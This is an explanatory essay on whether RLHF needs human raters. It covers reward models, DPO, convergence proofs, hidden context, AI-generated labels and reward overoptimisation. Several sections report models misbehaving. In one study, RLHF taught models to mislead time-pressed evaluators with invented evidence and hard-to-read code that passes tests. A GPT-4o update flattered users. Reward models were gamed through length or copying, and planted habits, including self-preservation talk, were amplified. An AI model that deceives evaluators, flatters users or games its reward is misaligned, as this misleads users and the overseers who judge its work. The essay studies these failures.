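# Does RLHF need a human in the loop? Training and evaluating models on machine-generated feedback

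## How RLHF works and where people act in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. People compare responses and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any response a numerical score. The language model is then trained to write responses that score well. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, most people can pick the more reassuring of two replies, even though nobody has a formula for writing one. Researchers developed RLHF on video games and simulated robots and began applying it to language models around 2019. In 2022 OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one component of post-training, which is all the training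 after a model's initial learning from web text.

Standard RLHF needs human judgments as data, but it does not need a person present while the policy (the language model in training) is learning. People label the data beforehand, and software then scores the policy's responses during training. The difference matters in practice because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly batches delivered over about six weeks.

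### One prompt through the pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the standard recipe for RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The recipe's steps are easiest to follow with a single prompt, such as Lambert's example of a user who is panicking because they have to give a presentation tomorrow.

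After its initial training, a model can only continue text, so it might extend the user's message or add stray web material instead of answering. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to reproduce those answers one token, or word fragment, at a time. The resulting model also becomes the reference policy, the fixed starting point for measuring how much the model changes in later stages.

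The fine-tuned model now writes two responses to the panicking user. Response A acknowledges the stress and suggests one practice run and an early night. Response B says it will be fine and tells the user to stop overthinking. A rater (whoever judges the responses) reads both and prefers A. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

A label records only which response the rater preferred, not why or how good either response was. As Lambert points out, the preferred response need not be correct, only better than the alternative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the longer answer, but the label doesn't show whether accuracy,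 caution or length decided it. To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer now produces one number instead of a next token. Fitting it to the labels requires a link between scores and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

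P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of −0.5. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% chance that a rater will choose A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, that loss is 0.13. If the rater chose B, it is 2.13, and the next update moves the two scores closer together. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A score of 1.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

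Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *RLHF Deciphered* that this step assumes that a numerical score can express what the user wants and that a machine-learning model can approximate that score. RLHF's theoretical guarantees depend on conditions like these.

In the last stage the policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Pursuing the score alone would be risky, since the reward model is only an approximation and the policy could settle on text that it scores too highly. The objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from the reference policy:

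maximise: expected reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight τ, written as β in many papers, sets how strongly departures from the reference policy are penalized.

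This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y,

policy(y | x) = reference policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Collecting the terms of the objective turns it into τ log Z(x) minus τ times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution above. The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two coincide.

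The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by τ. Suppose the reference policy gives only the two responses to the panicking user, A 25% of the time and B 75%. With the score difference of 2 and τ = 1, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, which raises A's share to 71%. A's share would be 95% at τ = 0.5 and 35% at τ = 4. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under the best policy, whatever its score.

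Real training only approximates this solution. Ouyang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.02, at which a score difference of 2 would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰. A penalty this weak allows very large shifts, so the length of the run also affects how far the model moves. During training on the reward, they also trained their preferred models on some ordinary web text to reverse drops in performance that RLHF had caused on public language benchmarks.

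### Dropping the reward model, keeping the labels

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearrange the same solution to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = τ log(policy / reference policy) + τ log Z(x). Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference of their rewards. The predicted probability of the rater's choice then depends only on the policy and the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy to make this prediction match the raters' choices, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

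DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh responses during training. It still needs preference labels, which people supply in the standard version. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as or better than PPO-based RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Human choices affect the policy more directly than in the original pipeline, but training can rely entirely on comparisons that people made long before.

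### The points at which people act

InstructGPT is unusually well documented, and its record shows human work at six points.

- People write demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test. They wrote the model answers for supervised fine-tuning.
- Researchers write the raters' instructions, and the wording can reach the finished model. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model picked this up.
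- Someone chooses the prompts. Contractors wrote the earliest ones; most later came from OpenAI's customers, with a cap of 200 per user. The choice decides what the policy practises, and nearly half of the customer prompts asked for open-ended writing.
- Raters label the responses. For reasons of cost, most comparisons had a single rater, although two raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.
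- People check the results. Raters compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data had played no part in training, and preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of cases. A separate group of raters, who had produced no training data, showed similar preferences.
- People decide when a run stops. Ouyang and colleagues trained all their reinforcement learning models for 256,000 episodes, an episode being one prompt and one response. According to Lambert, DeepSeek ran a main stage of its R1 reasoning model "until convergence", which leaves someone, or a rule that someone wrote, to decide when the benchmark curves have flattened.

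The instructions to raters changed during the project. When labelling training data, raters put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really cared about. Raters therefore judged the model by a different standard from the one used to train it. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the preferences belonged to a particular set of contractors, researchers and customers, and they do not claim that these were the right people to ask.

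### Who scores the policy

None of the six points requires a person to score the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used roughly 31,000 prompts without human labels in that stage, and the reward model supplied the reward in all 256,000 episodes. In this sense, most of the feedback that trains a policy in ordinary RLHF is already machine-generated.

Raters still had to rank between 132,000 and 297,000 responses before the reward model could be used, with four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts. Most of those responses came from the supervised models, and some came from earlier PPO policies. Human judgment therefore reached the policy indirectly, through a reward model trained on raters' rankings of other models' responses.

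Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a reward model can substitute for human raters by splitting their raters into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. The reward models were right 69.6% of the time on the held-out group, against 72.4% on the raters whose labels they had trained on. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would have. But this result applies to responses like those in the comparison data, and training changes what the policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues give this change as a reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate.

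The researchers also used the reward model's scores outside reinforcement learning, to select the final supervised models and to decide a contest between two authors over who could write the better introductory prompt for GPT-3.

In the formal description by Chaudhari and colleagues, the reward comes from "either a human or a function learned from human feedback". The update is calculated the same way in both cases. The calculation also doesn't depend on who produced the labels used to train the function, so a language model can produce them instead of human raters.

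### What "human in the loop" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and the answer for RLHF depends on which of them a speaker has in mind.

People may supply the labels, as standard RLHF and DPO both require. The labels can be old, though, and the raters need never have seen the model being trained on them. Rafailov and colleagues expect practitioners to reuse public preference datasets where they can. Outsiders cannot tell how much current commercial models rely on human labels because, as Lambert notes, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

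People may also label during training, judging the current policy's outputs to guide what it learns next. This is the strict sense of "human in the loop", and RLHF began that way. In the 2017 Atari work that Lambert treats as the field's primary reference, people compared clips of the agent's play while it was still learning, and the reward model kept updating on their choices. The InstructGPT recipe allows a slower version, in which labelling alternates with reinforcement learning and raters compare outputs from the best policy so far. A single pass is still a complete run of RLHF, and experiments can test whether collecting more labels during training is worth the added expense.

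Finally, people may supervise the training run. They read samples, track the reward and the KL divergence, test intermediate versions and stop the run if something looks wrong. This supervision doesn't depend on where the labels come from. Engineers can closely monitor a run whose reward is an automatic check of mathematical answers, or leave a run that uses only human labels unattended overnight. Stopping early can limit the damage from a poor reward model, but it doesn't correct the reward model.

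## What RLHF's guarantees require of the raters

Once the raters have finished, the rest of training depends on what the reward model has learned from their labels. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, fitting a reward model recovers the reward underlying the labels. These conditions concern how raters choose and which responses they compare, and none requires the raters to be human. Real labelling often violates them.

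### When the estimated reward converges

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that each response to a prompt has a true reward, which is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. In a language model, these features would be the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. They also assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The learner fits the weights to n such choices by maximum likelihood.

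Under these assumptions the estimated weights approach the true ones as labels accumulate. Leaving out a small correction term, the bound is

error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)), with probability at least 1 − δ,

where C is a constant. Four times as many labels halve the bound, and more features raise it. The number γ becomes small when rewards can lie far apart, because a comparison that one response almost always wins tells the learner little about the size of the gap.

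The error on the left side of the bound counts a mistake in a weight only to the extent that the compared responses differed in the corresponding feature. If no pair differed in politeness, the estimated weight on politeness could be very wrong and the bound would still hold.

The labels determine the reward only up to a constant, which Zhu and colleagues fix by requiring the weights to sum to zero. They also show that the estimate converges when the learner splits rankings into pairs, as in InstructGPT's training, although with enough data, fitting whole rankings at once would give a more accurate estimate from the same labels.

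Developers usually train a reward model's whole network, so its rewards are not linear in a fixed set of features. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, in which one term stays constant as the number of labels grows. They leave open whether a better proof could remove that term.

### Coverage, and why maximising the estimate can fail

Even under these ideal assumptions, a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can do badly. Zhu and colleagues prove this with one prompt and four possible responses. The two features that matter have true weights of −1 and 0.1.

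| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 with response 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | one with response 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | none |

Response 4 is the best. Response 3 beats response 2 by a full point, but Bradley–Terry raters are noisy, and the rater has a 27% chance of picking response 2 the one time the two are compared. That label is the only evidence about the first feature. If the rater picks response 2, the learner gives the feature a positive weight, and responses 1 and 2 look best. The policy then chooses one of them and loses at least a full point relative to response 4. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because responses 2 and 3 are still compared only once. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

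A pessimistic learner avoids this failure. It keeps all the weights reasonably consistent with the labels, scores each policy by the lowest reward any of those weights gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. The first feature's weight is very uncertain, so responses 1 and 2 have a poor worst case. The second feature's weight can be estimated accurately from the many comparisons between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in that feature. Response 4 therefore has a worst case close to its true reward, and the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

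Coverage in this sense requires comparisons that reveal the value of the good responses' features. Those comparisons can involve other responses, so the data can cover response 4 even though no rater saw it. The pessimistic learner will do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover, but the guarantee is weak for responses with features that the comparisons never tested.

The KL penalty is a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near text that resembles what raters compared. Zhu and colleagues present their analysis as a rationale for such penalties, and they link the failure of simple maximisation to overoptimisation, where scores keep rising after quality starts to fall. They also suggest asking raters to compare the pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover worst.

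### One reward for everyone

Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, but the Bradley–Terry model treats their disagreement as noise around a single shared reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label without being an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

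They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses compared equally often, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to a response's average chance of winning a comparison. This ranking can differ both from a ranking by the average value people place on each response and from what the majority prefers. Their proof uses three groups of raters, who value responses A, B and C as follows.

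| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Response A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. But 90% of raters prefer B to C, and this larger margin over C gives B a higher Borda count than A. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these win rates gives about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, but B actually wins 40% of the time. If C had not been in the data, A would have come first.

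Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise only to 0.53, so A would win. Social choice theorists have long known that the Borda count gives voters an incentive to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF gives raters the same incentive.

A better algorithm can't solve the problem in general. Suppose half the raters value B at 3 points more than A and the other half at 1 point less, so B is better on average. If the first half instead valued B at 1 point more and the other half at 3 points less, A would be better on average. The raters split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only their choices can tell them apart. Hiring more raters wouldn't help either, because their choices don't show how strongly each person feels.

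This matters most when a minority has much more at stake. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it means some students never learn how they could afford college.

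Some disagreement among raters is harmless. If hidden context only adds independent random noise of the same kind to each response's value, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value.

Conflicting instructions have a measurable effect, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues took a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, written to get round a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both kinds of label. Their partial remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. Judging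 responses by the bottom of that range reduced the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 points.

### Raters who see what matters

The convergence proof assumes that the reward behind the raters' labels is the true reward, so it doesn't account for qualities that raters fail to notice. For example, if raters judge summaries without time to read the original documents, they will tend to choose the summary that sounds more accurate. As labels accumulate, the reward model then becomes a better estimate of how accurate a summary sounds, rather than how accurate it is.

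The opposite mismatch occurs when raters have information that the reward model isn't given. For instance, their preferences might vary with the time of year, while the dataset leaves out the date. This is also hidden context, and developers can sometimes fix it by recording the missing information. That fix doesn't work when the raters missed an error, because the error never influenced any label.

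### Errors that cancel out

Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that each label deviates from its Bradley–Terry probability independently and by zero on average. If 11 raters who are each right 70% of the time judge the same pair and make independent errors, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single rater.

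Raters' errors can also be independent but biased in the same direction. If each rater tends to favour longer answers, the average of their judgments will too, and the reward model will reward length. Collecting more labels does not remove this systematic bias. Human raters are also prone to it, particularly when they all work from the same instructions. InstructGPT's excessive hedging may be an example.

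### Nothing in the proof requires a person

In the proof, a label is a random 0 or 1 whose odds depend on the difference between two rewards, so the result applies to any source of labels that behaves this way. Zhu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback as a similar idea in which another model does the labelling. If a language model supplies labels that meet the assumptions, the learner recovers the reward behind that model's choices.

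An AI rater might fit some of the assumptions better than people do. One model with one set of instructions is more likely to rate according to a single reward than 40 contractors with different tastes. But the estimate would then converge on that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

Human raters' labels make human preference the target of RLHF. More exactly, the target is the preference of the people who did the labelling, given their instructions, the time they had and what they were able to notice. Whether a machine can replace these people depends on what the developer wanted from them.

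### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters' judgments: extension, evidence and authority. Developers seldom say which one they have in mind, although it affects whom they should hire, how they should word the instructions and how they should handle disagreement.

Under extension, raters judge as the designers would if the designers had the time, so a designer who disagrees with a label has no reason to keep it. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They tested how often applicants for the rating work agreed with the researchers' own labels, and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off.

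A machine can fill this role. To check how well it does, the designers can label a sample of cases themselves, treat those labels as correct, and adjust the machine's instructions where its answers differ. They would test a contractor the same way. The sample labels still have to come from the designers, who need to label new cases when the model starts producing responses unlike those they checked.

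When a rater's judgment serves as evidence, it gives designers a reason to change their minds about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work in this category because its researchers mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

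For questions of fact, raters need to be accurate, so a model that is more accurate than the available people is a better source of labels. But one model's labels largely repeat the same opinion, so asking it a thousand times adds much less information than asking different experts. For community views, each person in a representative sample supplies evidence just by answering, because that person's view is part of what the designers want to know. A model can only predict the answers. Its predictions may be good, but establishing that requires a survey of real people, and a new survey when opinions change.

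When raters have authority, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, and the designers have a reason to follow their decision even if they think it is mistaken. Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer agree to be bound by them. He recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

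A machine doesn't meet the first condition, because even an accurate forecast of how the public would vote is not a vote. Coyne is less categorical. He suggests that a model applying written principles might supply evidence or, in some sense, authority, depending on what it draws on from its training text. That is hard to reconcile with his own conditions, because the people whose writing ends up in training data are not a representative sample. Collective Constitutional AI, which he also discusses, is more convincing. A representative group exercises the authority by choosing the principles, and a model applies them to individual responses the group never saw.

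Ordinary human labelling doesn't meet these conditions either. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with its researchers can't claim that the raters speak for the public. Coyne warns that advertising such a process as public input would let developers appear to share responsibility while keeping it themselves.

### Where human raters fall short

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. They used questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct. The gold standard was QuALITY's human-written answer key for the reading questions and automatic tests for the programs.

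After RLHF, the models convinced more of the evaluators but were no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. On the reading task, the model learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed the tests that evaluators devised. Nobody had set out to train a deceptive model. Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more of the errors, but commercial raters also work under time pressure.

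Feedback from very large numbers of people can fail in a different way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's account from May 2025, lists several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

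The ratings were real human feedback, but they recorded whether a user liked an answer at that moment, not whether it had served the user well. Small-scale trials with users had also looked positive. A few expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It later committed to blocking releases based on such impressions even when the metrics look good. People gave the feedback that contributed to the problem and also did the testing that nearly caught it, but the two groups were judging different things.

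Raters may also judge every response correctly and still teach the model something unwanted, because they can only choose between the responses they receive. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this with a model they had trained to link the quality of its answers to an irrelevant habit. On prompts containing "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers built preference labels from the best and worst of each four.

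In 41% of the pairs, the preferred answer contained the keyword "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse occurred in 0.12%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its labels nevertheless scored the answer with the keyword higher in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning on that reward raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%, and DPO had the same effect.

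Human raters produced the same pattern. When Hahm and colleagues had people label the pairs, the keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 36% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 1.3%. The raters were right to prefer the better answers, but their labels didn't record why they chose them. In the terms of the convergence result, this is a failure of coverage. The comparisons seldom varied the keyword while holding quality fixed, so the learner couldn't separate the two.

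The same procedure, followed by picking the highest-scoring of several answers, also amplified brand promotion, sexist claims and talk of self-preservation. Existing methods for making RLHF more robust did not fully solve the problem without lowering the quality of the answers. The experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice, since the researchers created the link between quality and habit themselves. When they made answers with and without the habit about equally good, the amplification disappeared.

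Labels attributed to human raters may also come from language models. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

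Both studies measured writing tasks, and the rate of chatbot use in preference labelling could be higher or lower. It would be harder to measure, because a choice between A and B leaves no text to analyse. If many workers consult the same chatbot, their errors are not independent, so agreement between workers is no longer a sign of quality. A developer who pays for human judgments may receive a chatbot's judgments, with no record of which chatbot made them or what the worker asked it.

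## Collecting human labels once or throughout training

Training changes what the policy writes, so labels on its early responses may be a poor guide to its later ones. Developers can collect new labels as the policy changes, but this costs money and delays training. Whether it is worthwhile depends largely on how far training moves the policy's responses from those that raters have already judged.

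### Labels gathered during play

RLHF began with labels gathered during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents (programs that act in a simulated world) to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agents had no access to the game scores or the robot tasks' built-in rewards. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned from a reward model's scores. Software sent a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Labels came fastest at the start, and the rate halved each time the run doubled in length.

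People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

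Christiano and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by repeating the training with labels collected only at the beginning. The agents did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of good play, and the agent pursued that part. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, not just beforehand.

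The labels in that test, however, came from a program rather than from people. The program could see the true score and always chose the clip that had earned more. Early labels therefore failed even though they contained no mistakes. The result is good evidence that labels need to be recent, but it doesn't show that a person has to supply them.

The timing of human labels was also harder to control because contractors worked at uneven rates. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this concentrated the labels in narrow parts of some games. That may be one reason training on human labels often gave slightly worse results on Atari than training on the same number of labels from the program.

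### From continuous labelling to batches

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models and used human raters to compare the two schedules. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters chose the best of four responses.

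In the offline version, raters saw only responses from the original model. In the online version, they judged the current policy's responses throughout a run of 2 million episodes. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, and training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Raters from the same pool then compared the finished models.

| Task | Labels for each model | Online model preferred | Offline model preferred |
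|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online labels made no clear difference to style but seemed to help with summaries, where the offline Reddit model often got facts wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Ziegler and colleagues give the online model's share on Reddit as 71%. Either figure needs some caution, because they could not afford to repeat the runs with human raters. In the same evaluation, a Reddit model trained on 30,000 labels beat one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases. If chance can make the model with fewer labels win by that much, it could also account for much of the online model's lead.

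Online collection also made it harder to check the raters' work. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, tested them with questions whose answers it already knew. Those questions used responses from the original model, so raters could more easily tell them from the real questions as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels.

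Ziegler and colleagues partly blame these difficulties for a problem they missed during training. Their 60,000-label models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Raters preferred the results to human-written reference summaries in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and a rater in a hurry could check for it. More frequent labels could not have fixed this, because the raters were rewarding the copying.

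Ziegler and colleagues recommended a compromise. Developers would collect a batch of labels, train a reward model and keep it fixed while the policy trained. They would then collect labels on the new policy's responses and repeat. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) followed this plan for Reddit posts. Each batch mixed summaries from the current policy with others from the initial policy, human writers and several baselines. InstructGPT's raters likewise judged some responses from earlier PPO policies.

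Other developers collected labels more often. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh human labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) says the Anthropic researchers did this because their reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses, which were scarce in the data. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the production pipeline as "rarely a single pass", with repeated updates to the preference data and the reward models.

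### A run that nobody was watching

Even when fresh labels are collected throughout training, someone still needs to monitor the run. During Ziegler and colleagues' project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy received the highest reward for the text raters liked least. A mistake like this usually produces gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

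Better labels would have made this worse, because the reversed reward would have steered the policy towards bad text more accurately. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater who noticed a problem halt the training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line. Raters can't do this in standard RLHF.

### Why a fixed reward model stops working

Suppose that longer answers are always better among the responses raters compare, perhaps because the short ones leave something out. The reward model learns to favour length, and training then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any in the labelled data. Their scores keep rising even though the extra length no longer helps. A few labels on these answers would expose the mistake, but the dataset has none. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, having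 seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses may not lead to the best policy. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly has to make errors somewhere, and fitting it to the labels keeps those errors small on responses that are common in the data. Once the policy writes different responses, another reward model would be more accurate, but the old labels aren't enough to identify it.

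A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly in a production system. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model that its developers improved with successive batches of preference data. Their reward models correctly predicted only about 55–60% of choices in later batches of one kind of chat data and 50–55% in another. Guessing would get 50% in both cases. Adding a new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch. Changes in the policy were probably not the only cause of the low accuracy, since the product was changing too. Raters also disagree with one another, so even a good reward model would score well below 100%.

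### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a policy trains against a fixed reward model. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against those models and checked the results with the gold model.

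They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Both curves start at zero, the average for the starting policy. α and β depend on the method and the reward model, so they differ between the two curves. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β how quickly overoptimisation reduces them.

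With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives the results below. The third column follows from the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n.

| d | KL divergence | Responses to choose from (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2. By d = 4, the highest-scoring response is on average no better than one picked at random. The reward model's scores keep rising, so they can't be used to detect the decline.

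With the same invented numbers, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d = e³, about 20, and return to zero at e⁴, about 55. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but Gao and colleagues advise against comparing the two methods by KL divergence, since some changes to a policy increase it without affecting quality.

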